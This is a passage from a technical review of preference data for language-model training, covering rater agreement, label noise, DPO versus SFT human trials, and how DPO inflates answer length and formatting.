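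Many preference datasets record how strongly a rater preferred an answer as well as which answer they preferred. Their developers often report a quadratic weighted κ, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between the two ends counts 16 times as much as one between neighbouring points. Weighted figures are therefore not directly comparable with the two examples above.

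### Agreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used individual judgements from two widely used datasets to measure rater agreement, and reported a quadratic weighted κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. MultiPref's raters compared the two answers directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness, and the paper derived the preference from the difference between the scores.

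Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had reported much higher figures in *HelpSteer2*. Their κ for helpfulness scores was 0.465 at the start of data collection, 0.706 after improvements and 0.791 after final filtering. These figures are for scores of single answers, and subtracting one noisy score from another tends to give a noisier result. Zhang and colleagues also put back the judgements that HelpSteer2's developers had removed.

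The developers plausibly improved the labels by clarifying the guidelines for awkward cases, such as unclear prompts, and removing annotators who consistently disagreed with others. But they also collected up to five judgements per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and eventually excluded about half of all annotations. This selection raises κ whether or not the labels improve. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, and keeping those three would produce perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, and most HelpSteer2 samples had only three raters initially, but the final κ still overstates how well people agree before filtering.

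The higher κ for HelpSteer2 doesn't show that separate scores work better than comparisons, because the prompts, answers and raters all differ. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, held these constant. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers. The result concerns aesthetic judgement, where people use a numerical scale in different ways, and may not carry over to factual answers.

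### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone expressed only a slight preference or a tie. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and a pair could have several causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently.

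| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
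| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from people wanting different things, not from mistakes. Their evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and two answers can differ greatly in length without length being the reason the raters disagreed. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a κ of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

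### Three causes of low agreement

Low agreement can come from careless labelling, from answers that are nearly equal in quality, or from raters who apply different standards. Separating these causes takes repeated judgements of the same pair, because a single label can't distinguish them.

| Cause | When the same rater sees the pair again | When different raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | The choice changes even on clear pairs | Disagreements follow no pattern |
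| Near-equal answers | The choice changes mainly on pairs with a slight preference | Raters split fairly evenly |
| Different standards | The choice stays the same | The same raters disagree in the same direction on many pairs |

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used two checks for carelessness. Annotators judged some pairs again after a delay, with the order of the answers reversed, and they also received some pairs of identical answers.

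*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and three days later ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better. A lower rate is expected when two answers are close in quality, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

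Self-agreement also limits how much agreement to expect between people. Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every pair but gives the opposite label 20% of the time. If the rater labels each pair twice and the errors are independent, the two labels match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Two raters with identical standards and the same error rate would also agree on only 68% of pairs, and their κ would be 0.36.

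Raters' standards are harder to measure, because the reasons they give for a choice may not be the real ones. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a simple model to each annotator's past safety labels to find which features of a text led that person to call it unsafe. If two annotators' labels are both predictable but from different features, their disagreement is probably not due to carelessness. The method was used on safe-or-unsafe labels, not preference pairs, but a similar one could show that one rater consistently rewards brevity and another detail. The researchers also distinguish vague instructions from real differences in values, since clearer wording helps only with the first, but they acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart.

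### Swapped choices and inconsistent annotators

Wu tested whether people notice when someone reverses a preference they have just given. Fifty participants recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% drew no objection. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

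The 91% figure overstates how arbitrary the original preferences were. The page did not show the other answer for comparison, and in 34.5% of cases the written reason matched the answer the participant originally chose. In 21% it matched the substituted answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Ordinary labelling involves no swaps, so the experiment does not measure how many labels in real datasets are wrong, but it does suggest that a written justification is weak evidence that a label is sound. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which, with the answers in random order, corresponds to a κ of about 0.12.

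Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people score single items on a scale up to 100. In PRISM, which covers model answers, the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 19.9% of 683 pairs of very similar items. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of paired ratings for paraphrased prompts differed by more than 30 points.

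These errors did not average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any large group of annotators would reverse some close verdicts, so the difference in averages is the stronger evidence. That difference could still partly reflect the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Both datasets use single scores, often on contentious subjects, and comparisons between concrete answers may be more stable.

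Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss annotators who interpret a term differently from the developer. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer every time and pass every check, even if the developer meant "useful to this person".

### What label noise does to DPO

Let p be the probability that a rater with no lapses prefers one answer, and suppose a share e of the labels is then flipped at random. The probability in the training data becomes:

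$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The log-odds, which DPO trains its implicit rewards to match, fall by about 52%, from 2.20 to 1.05. A 60% preference becomes 56%, and its log-odds fall by about 40%. Random flips don't change which answer is ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but they shrink strong preferences the most, so clear wins look more like marginal ones.

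Several experiments have added flips deliberately. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary DPO on GSM8K, the school maths problems, changed as follows:

| Labels flipped | DPO win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% |
| 10% | 56.2% |
| 20% | 47.6% |
| 30% | 42.1% |

*CompassDPO* (2026) also found ordinary DPO highly sensitive to flipping 10 to 30% of the preferences in safety data. Both papers propose replacements for DPO, which is a reason to present it at its weakest, but a decline is unsurprising given the loss of log-odds.

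One label per pair is rarely enough to tell whether that label was flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates the lowest possible error rate for someone who knows the true preference probabilities and considers each label equally likely to be sound or flipped. The error rate is 10% for a pair in which one answer is preferred with 90% probability, and 40% when that probability is 60%. Collecting a second judgement of the same pair adds information that reanalysing the first cannot provide.

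Their own method starts from an ordinary DPO model, gives less weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions, and can eventually reverse them. They report that its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30%, and that it beat DPO trained on clean labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats pairs as clean, flipped or tied. It did best among the methods the paper compared on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at flip rates from 5 to 30%.

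These tests all use randomly flipped labels, but real disagreement between raters is often systematic. A method that overrides labels when they conflict with the model's predictions cannot distinguish a mistake from a minority standard. If the model has already learned to favour long answers, labels that favour short ones will be among the first that the method overrides.

Pooling labels also hides which pairs raters disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models separated the answers in diverging pairs about as sharply as in pairs where raters agreed, even when training used every individual judgement. On MultiPref, a language-model judge also named a winner about equally often, for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement.

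### When a taste for length is all that raters share

Disagreement among raters can change what their pooled labels measure, as well as weaken the signal. If raters differ about substance but all slightly prefer longer answers, pooling their labels can leave mainly the preference for length. This is a deduction, which the table illustrates with three invented raters. It shows how much each feature adds to the log-odds that a rater prefers the answer that has it.

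| Rater | Worked examples | Caveats | Technical terms | Greater length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Ben | 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Carla | −1 | 0 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |

Each rater cares more about substance than about length. If two answers differ only in that one has worked examples, Anna prefers it 73% of the time, Ben 50% and Carla 27%, which averages to 50%. If they differ only in length, each rater prefers the longer one 60% of the time, so the pooled rate is also 60%. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 55, although ordinary training runs stop far short of that.

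In the nearest test, Wu swapped labels at random when training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Over the same range, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 4.5 points in the smaller model, so a developer watching accuracy could miss the change. With half the labels swapped, the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 but the rank correlation reached 0.39. Labels that random contain no information about length, so part of the effect must come from the reward model itself. Wu tested random errors rather than conflicting standards, and did not use DPO. A direct test would train one DPO model on each rater's labels and another on the pooled labels, then compare their answer lengths.

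Other evidence for the assumptions is mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, annotators' judgements of pairs correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning, which fits the idea that people agree more readily about the surface of an answer. But length was the most common source of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' list, so a taste for long answers is far from universal. Raters' preferences about substance do not always cancel out either. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness and only 0.06 with verbosity. The deduction therefore applies best to prompts with no correct answer, where raters can have opposite tastes.

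Adding raters makes the labels more repeatable without making them more valid. When two answers differ only in length, a majority of Anna, Ben and Carla picks the longer one 65% of the time. A majority of 101 such raters picks it about 98% of the time. Two separate panels of that size would agree on about 96% of these pairs, with a κ of about 0.9 on left-or-right labels. Their verdicts would still reflect little except which answer was longer. To find out whether labels depend on quality, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as questions with known answers or pairs whose answers are equally long.

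## Blind trials of models trained each way

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) used a blind trial to test SFT and preference data that experts had built by hand. Over about a year, seven experts questioned language models on subjects such as theology, medicine and politics. They judged the answers against an ethical framework drawn from Islamic scholarship. The framework covers reasoning and presentation as well as conclusions. For example, an answer should distinguish points scholars agree on from those on which they legitimately differ.

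When at least one model's answer to a prompt was unacceptable, the experts wrote, edited or approved a better one. This produced about 2,800 examples for SFT. Pairing acceptable answers with ones the experts had rejected produced about 5,400 preference pairs.

### Three models, all trained with DPO

The researchers trained three models from the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 checkpoint. Each went through an SFT stage and then a DPO stage.

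| Model | SFT stage | DPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | General data | General pairs |
| SFT-Only | General data and the experts' answers | General pairs |
| SFT+DPO | General data and the experts' answers | General pairs and the experts' pairs |

The "SFT-Only" model used the experts' data only for SFT, but it also had DPO training on about 190,000 general pairs. In the SFT+DPO model, the experts' pairs made up under 3% of about 195,000 pairs. Comparing the two models therefore measures the effect of adding the experts' pairs to training that already includes DPO, not the difference between DPO and SFT on chosen answers alone.

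All the prompts in the pairs were already in the SFT data. Experts had written the chosen answer in 91% of the pairs, so the model had probably seen most of the chosen answers during SFT. The rejected answers were the main new material, but the general pairs diluted any effect they had.

### What the experts preferred

The three senior experts who led the work each wrote 50 new prompts for the trial. Six of the 150 prompts closely rephrased a training prompt, which could have raised the SFT-Only model's win rate by at most two percentage points. Each expert judged all the prompts in all three comparisons, seeing the answers in random order without the models' names. They could choose either answer, call a tie between two good answers, or mark both as failing. Their instructions put factual correctness first and consistency with the framework second.

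The percentages below are shares of all judgements, including ties and "both fail".

| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against SFT-Only | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against SFT+DPO | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT-Only against SFT+DPO | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The experts' SFT answers had a large effect for their number, at only about 0.1% of the SFT data. But the gain was uneven, as the SFT-Only model won 80.0% of judgements on one expert's prompts and only 33.3% and 40.7% on the other two experts'. All three judges had supervised the writing of the training answers, so they may have recognised the style of a model trained on them, even without its name. This matters less when comparing SFT-Only with SFT+DPO, because both models learned from those answers.

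Adding the pairs had a much smaller effect. SFT+DPO led SFT-Only by 7.1 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

### Why 450 judgements are not 450 independent results

Each comparison produced about 450 judgements, but on only 150 pairs of answers. If one answer cites an invented source, all three experts will probably prefer the other, so a single flaw produces three wins. If the experts always agreed, 450 judgements would contain no more information about the models than 150.

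Sencar and colleagues therefore tested significance at the level of the prompt:

1. For each prompt, they took the outcome that at least two of the three experts had chosen.
2. They excluded prompts on which all three experts chose different outcomes. This removed 25.3% of the prompts in the comparison of SFT-Only with SFT+DPO.
3. They also set aside majority verdicts of "tie" or "both fail", leaving the decisive prompts, on which one model had won.
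4. They calculated how often chance alone would give the leading model at least as many wins, if each decisive prompt were a fair coin toss.

For k wins in n decisive prompts, the last step is a one-sided binomial test:

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

The paper does not give the numbers of wins and decisive prompts for this comparison, but 30 wins in 52 decisive prompts would produce the reported p-value of 0.166. SFT+DPO won 126 judgements and SFT-Only won 94. Applying the same formula to those 220 judgements as if they were independent gives a much lower p-value of about 0.02.

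Part of the difference between 0.02 and 0.166 comes from information that the majority vote discards. A unanimous verdict counts the same as a two-to-one verdict, and a prompt with one win and two ties counts as a tie. A test that kept all three judgements but resampled whole prompts would use more of the data while still allowing for the dependence between judgements of the same prompt. Neither test accounts for the chance that a different panel of experts, or a second training run of each model, would give a different result.

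### Agreement close to chance

The three experts rarely agreed on individual prompts. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.142 overall. It was 0.183 for Baseline against SFT-Only and 0.151 for Baseline against SFT+DPO. For SFT-Only against SFT+DPO it was only 0.036, so one expert's verdict barely helped predict another's.

Some of this disagreement concerned where to set the standard, as the experts' separate results for SFT-Only against SFT+DPO show:

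| Expert | SFT-Only better | SFT+DPO better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of team 1 | 10.7% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 29.3% |
| Leader of team 2 | 24.0% | 37.3% | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| Leader of team 3 | 28.0% | 36.7% | 21.3% | 14.0% |

The first expert failed both answers on 44 prompts, and the second did so on only one. Kappa counts "tie" against "both fail" as a disagreement, although neither verdict favours a model. The first expert's ratings put SFT-Only very slightly ahead, although the paper describes the direction of the results as consistent across all three experts. Only the second expert's preference for SFT+DPO was statistically significant on its own.

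People often disagree about which output is better when two models are close in quality. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study for the original DPO paper, two people agreed on 87% of pairs when one summary came from a model set to choose its words very randomly, which usually lost. They agreed on only 65% of pairs when one summary came from the DPO model, which was much closer in quality to its opponent.

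### Did the pairs make some answers worse?

SFT+DPO beat the Baseline slightly less often than SFT-Only did, and more of its comparisons with the Baseline were rated "both fail" (18.8% versus 14.4%). Sencar and colleagues checked how the same expert had judged the same prompts when comparing SFT-Only with the Baseline. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Expert | "Both fail" with SFT+DPO | Also "both fail" with SFT-Only | SFT-Only had won | SFT-Only had tied or lost |
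|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of team 1 | 47 | 38 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Leader of team 2 | 21 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Leader of team 3 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

The first expert judged that every model failed on most of these prompts. The other two experts preferred SFT-Only's answer on 16 prompts where they failed SFT+DPO's. The researchers conclude that the DPO stage made the model worse on some prompts it had previously handled well.

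The last column of the table is a reason for caution. Experts were supposed to record a tie when both answers were good, and a win for the Baseline when its answer was clearly better. If the Baseline's answers were the same in both comparisons, as seems likely, the second expert accepted 14 of them in one comparison and failed them in the other. Inconsistent judging could therefore explain some of the apparent regressions. SFT+DPO still won more often than it lost in the direct comparison.

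### Answer length in the trial

The experts' data more than doubled the average length of the answers.

| Model | Mean words | Median words | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 152 | 151 | 391 |
| SFT-Only | 340 | 260 | 2,188 |
| SFT+DPO | 335 | 289 | 913 |

Longer answers also tended to win. The correlation between a model's extra length over the Baseline and winning the comparison was 0.355 for SFT-Only and 0.245 for SFT+DPO. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes with length, about 13% and 6%. The correlations don't show whether judges preferred length itself or what the extra words contained. Under the framework, answers should give context and describe scholarly disagreement, and the judging instructions included completeness as a criterion, so a better answer would often have to be longer.

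Sencar and colleagues argue that length does not explain the difference between SFT-Only and SFT+DPO, because the two models' mean answer lengths are almost equal. But a few extremely long answers raised SFT-Only's mean, and the median answer was 29 words longer for SFT+DPO. A correlation between length and winning for this pair of models would have been a better check, but the paper reports none.

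### How many prompts a trial needs

A non-significant result can mean that two models are equally good or that the trial was too small to separate them. The usual way to tell these apart is to calculate power, the probability that a trial will detect a real difference of a given size. Let q be the share of decisive prompts that the better model wins. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of decisive prompts needed is approximately:

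$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. SFT+DPO won 126 of the 220 decisive judgements, or 57.3%. If its true share of decisive prompts were the same, a trial would need about 290 decisive prompts.

The last column below assumes that 52 in every 150 prompts are decisive, the rate that fits the reported p-value.

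| True share won by the better model | Decisive prompts needed | Total prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | About 1,800 |
| 57.3% | 290 | About 840 |
| 60% | 153 | About 440 |
| 65% | 67 | About 190 |

With only 52 decisive prompts, the trial had roughly 22% power to detect a true share of 57.3%, so it would have missed a real advantage of that size almost four times out of five. The result is therefore weak evidence either way on whether the pairs helped. Since 57.3% is an uncertain estimate, a repeat should plan for a smaller advantage. Having more experts judge the same 150 prompts would reduce the noise in each verdict but would not add prompts on which the models could differ.

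### Other human trials

The 2023 DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues allows only an indirect comparison of DPO and SFT by human raters. Excluding ties, the DPO model beat an RLHF model in 58% of comparisons, and the SFT model beat the same RLHF model in 43%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of DPO beating SFT would be (58/42) ÷ (43/57), or about 1.8, a win rate of 65%. The sample sizes were 272 for DPO and 122 for SFT, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 74% even if every judgement was independent. This SFT model was trained on human-written summaries and was the starting point for DPO. Only GPT-4 judged the SFT model trained on chosen answers.

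Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, came closer to isolating the effect of the rejected answers, although they did not use DPO. Their loss penalises the model until the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin, and an added SFT term replaces the reference policy. They started from a 770-million-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. It wrote eight summaries of each post, and a larger model trained on human preferences ranked them. One version had further SFT on the best of the eight, while the other trained on pairs drawn from the same kind of ranking.

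For each of 100 posts, three crowdworkers then compared four anonymous summaries shown in random order. The majority chose the summary from the model trained on pairs for 73% of the posts, the human-written reference for 13%, and the summary from the model with further SFT for 5%. The model with neither kind of further training also won 5%, and 4% had no clear winner. Picking one winner from four exaggerates small differences, but the average quality ratings also favoured training on pairs, at 3.82 against 3.32 for further SFT. In the researchers' automatic tests, summaries from the model trained on pairs averaged 37.5 words, about a third longer than those from further SFT. When they grouped summaries by length relative to the reference, the model trained on pairs still had the higher ratings.

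The same paper compares training on pairs with SFT on the chosen summaries alone, using the original human-labelled pairs but with a model as the judge. The judge rated the pair-trained model's summaries above the human-written references 82.9% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the SFT model's summaries.

In a more recent crowd trial, *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) tested a spoken assistant that watches video from a wearable camera and decides when to offer help with a physical task. Kim fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on recordings of human instructors, then ran DPO on 5,335 pairs of the model's own outputs. The chosen output in each pair was the one whose timing best matched the instructor's. Crowdworkers watched two versions of a clip that differed only in the assistant's speech, with the sides randomised. They preferred DPO in 36.1% of judgements and SFT in 33.3%, and called a tie in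 30.6% (p = 0.60).

DPO nevertheless improved timing, as the pairs had trained it to do, raising the F1 score from 0.274 to 0.324. But the similarity between the assistant's words and the instructor's fell from 0.684 to 0.649, and Kim suggests that viewers gave the two changes about equal weight. Training on preference labels based on one measurable property can improve that property without making people prefer the result.

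*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. The model scored its own new answers and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, over more than one round. The researchers themselves judged the answers blind, with three people per pair and a majority vote. The model's lead over an SFT baseline grew with each round. Later rounds also added new prompts and more training, so the growing lead cannot be credited to the rejected answers alone.

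Two other studies are less useful here. In *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025), people ranked four models' paraphrases in 260 sets and placed the DPO model first more often than the SFT model. But the two models were trained on different datasets, and the paper gives the DPO model's share of first places as 40% in the text and 49% in a figure caption, against 33% for SFT. Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, studied spoken descriptions of lecture slides for people who are blind or have low vision. Four such people judged 400 pairs of descriptions without knowing their source, but two language models made the comparison between DPO and SFT. Each judged every pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the same description won both times. This controls position bias more strictly than random order does, but it does not show which model listeners would prefer.

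The four trials with the most detailed results differ in what they compared as well as in who judged:

| Trial | Models compared | Judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sencar and colleagues | The same recipe with and without the experts' pairs | 3 experts, 150 prompts | 28.0% with the pairs, 20.9% without, the rest ties or "both fail" |
| Kim | SFT, with and without DPO afterwards | Crowdworkers, 252 to 267 judgements | 36.1% with DPO, 33.3% without, the rest ties |
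| Rafailov and colleagues | SFT and DPO, each against RLHF | Volunteers, 122 and 272 judgements | DPO won 58% and SFT 43%, ties left out |
| Zhao and colleagues, on SLiC-HF | Further SFT and training on pairs, from one starting model | 3 crowdworkers per post, 100 posts | Best of four summaries: 73% for pairs, 5% for further SFT |

The gains were largest in the two summarisation trials, where the pairs were based on people's overall preferences between summaries, either recorded or predicted. Kim's pairs ranked outputs by timing alone, and the expert pairs in Sencar and colleagues' trial were a small addition to a model that had already learned from the experts' answers. None of the four trials had people compare DPO directly with SFT on the same chosen answers. Such a trial would need two models trained from the same checkpoint and, to detect an advantage as small as the one Sencar and colleagues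 found, several hundred prompts.

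## How length and formatting grow

SFT teaches a model the length and layout of its target answers along with their content. DPO trains on the difference between chosen and rejected answers, so if a small difference in length or layout recurs across the dataset, the model can move well past both answers in that direction. Geng and colleagues tested this with bold section headings, which are easy to count and vary.

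Researchers took prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, added a request for bolded sections, and had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model write answers with an exact number of bolded sections. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the bolded sections in its answers to new prompts. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 bolded sections per answer.

| Training | Average sections afterwards |
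|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers lowered the model's average number of sections part of the way to three. DPO with three-section answers as the chosen ones raised it to 81, or 27 times as many as any training answer contained. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the model made nearly every word its own heading. The results for reversed and equal pairs show that this effect depended on which answer had more sections. SFT on nine-section answers also produced an average above nine, which imitation alone does not explain. A few answers that repeated headings many times could have produced such an average, but the means don't show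 whether this happened.

No answer in the pairs had more than three sections, so the formula for DPO's optimum cannot predict the 81. The jump must come from how the model generalises. Weight changes that favour a third heading over stopping at two plausibly favour a fourth and a fifth too. As in the earlier example with three possible answers, probability moved to answers outside the data.

This is an extreme case. The pairs differed consistently in one feature, and the researchers tried several learning rates and values of β before choosing the best run. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, so such runaway growth is less likely.

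### Longer chosen answers in the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, made the first close study of length under DPO. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two public datasets in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones:

| Dataset | Mean tokens, chosen | Mean tokens, rejected |
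|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 37.9 | 35.2 |

The differences are about 5% and 8%, yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers, as expected.

DPO can lengthen answers by changing the probability of the marker that ends them. When the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, DPO lowers the probability of stopping where the rejected answer stopped and raises the probability of continuing at every point before the chosen answer ends. Pairs with a shorter chosen answer have the opposite effect. If more pairs have a longer chosen answer, the model becomes less likely to stop overall, and nothing in the loss keeps its answers to the lengths in the data.

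Answers also grew longer early in training. In a run on the dialogues with β at 0.1, they were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4, was highest at that point. Further training made the answers longer without raising the win rate. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly learns to produce longer answers, which the judge also favours, but fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

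Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset. On answers that the trained model had written, length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variation. They take this as evidence that DPO exploits length outside its training data, but some of the correlation would appear even if the model had no preference for length. When a model writes an answer, each token's log-ratio is positive on average, because that average is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. The implicit reward sums these log-ratios, so longer answers tend to have larger rewards.

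*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used the human judgements in MultiPref. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters who chose a winner picked the longer one 73% of the time. The researchers first ran SFT on the answers that most raters had chosen, then DPO on the individual judgements. Average answer length rose from 289 tokens after SFT to 385 after DPO for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 310 to 378 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These figures may understate the growth, because the test cut answers off at 512 tokens.

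Changing only the preference labels can change the length of a trained model's answers. In the pairs that Geng and colleagues labelled by model size, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. After GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, the model trained on its labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the size-based labels.

### How summing over tokens makes the loss depend on length

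Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the DPO loss would depend on length even if the labels did not. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a longer answer has more terms.

Suppose one answer has 200 tokens and the other has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The change per token is the same, but the log-ratio is 10 for the long answer and 5 for the short one. With β at 0.1, the long answer's implicit reward is 0.5 higher.

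| | Chosen answer is the long one | Chosen answer is the short one |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the chosen answer | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Implied probability that a rater prefers it | 62% | 38% |
| Weight of the pair in the next update | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Lead after averaging over tokens | 0 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues call the first reward overestimated and the second underestimated, and argue that pairs with overestimated rewards dominate training and make answers longer. The table shows that DPO gives such pairs less weight. They can still dominate, because a 200-token chosen answer pushes up the probability of twice as many tokens as a 100-token one. If both answers lose probability, as they often do in DPO, the signs reverse because the longer answer has the larger total drop. Summing therefore makes the loss depend on length, but only experiments can show whether this lengthens answers.

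In one such experiment, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each set, once with DPO and once with SamPO, their modified loss that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks.

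| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO on the second set lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0, compared with 33.9 after SamPO. Both methods used the same pairs, so the drop came at least partly from DPO's loss function. The experiment measured benchmark scores, not answer length, so it doesn't show how much of the usual growth in answer length comes from summing.

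### A penalty on length

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts α for every token in an answer. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and gives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\right]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The added term works as a penalty despite its plus sign because it attributes part of the rater's preference to length, which leaves less for the model to learn. If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term adds 1, and the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

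With the penalty, answers stayed close in length to the SFT model's. At the same β, the win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Keeping the win rate while shortening the answers is a good result because the GPT-4 judge tends to favour long answers.

Park and colleagues also compared two groups of models whose answers were about the same length. One group was trained with a small β and a length penalty, the other with a β of 0.5 and no penalty. The penalised models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. A developer who controls length only by raising β therefore loses improvements unrelated to length.

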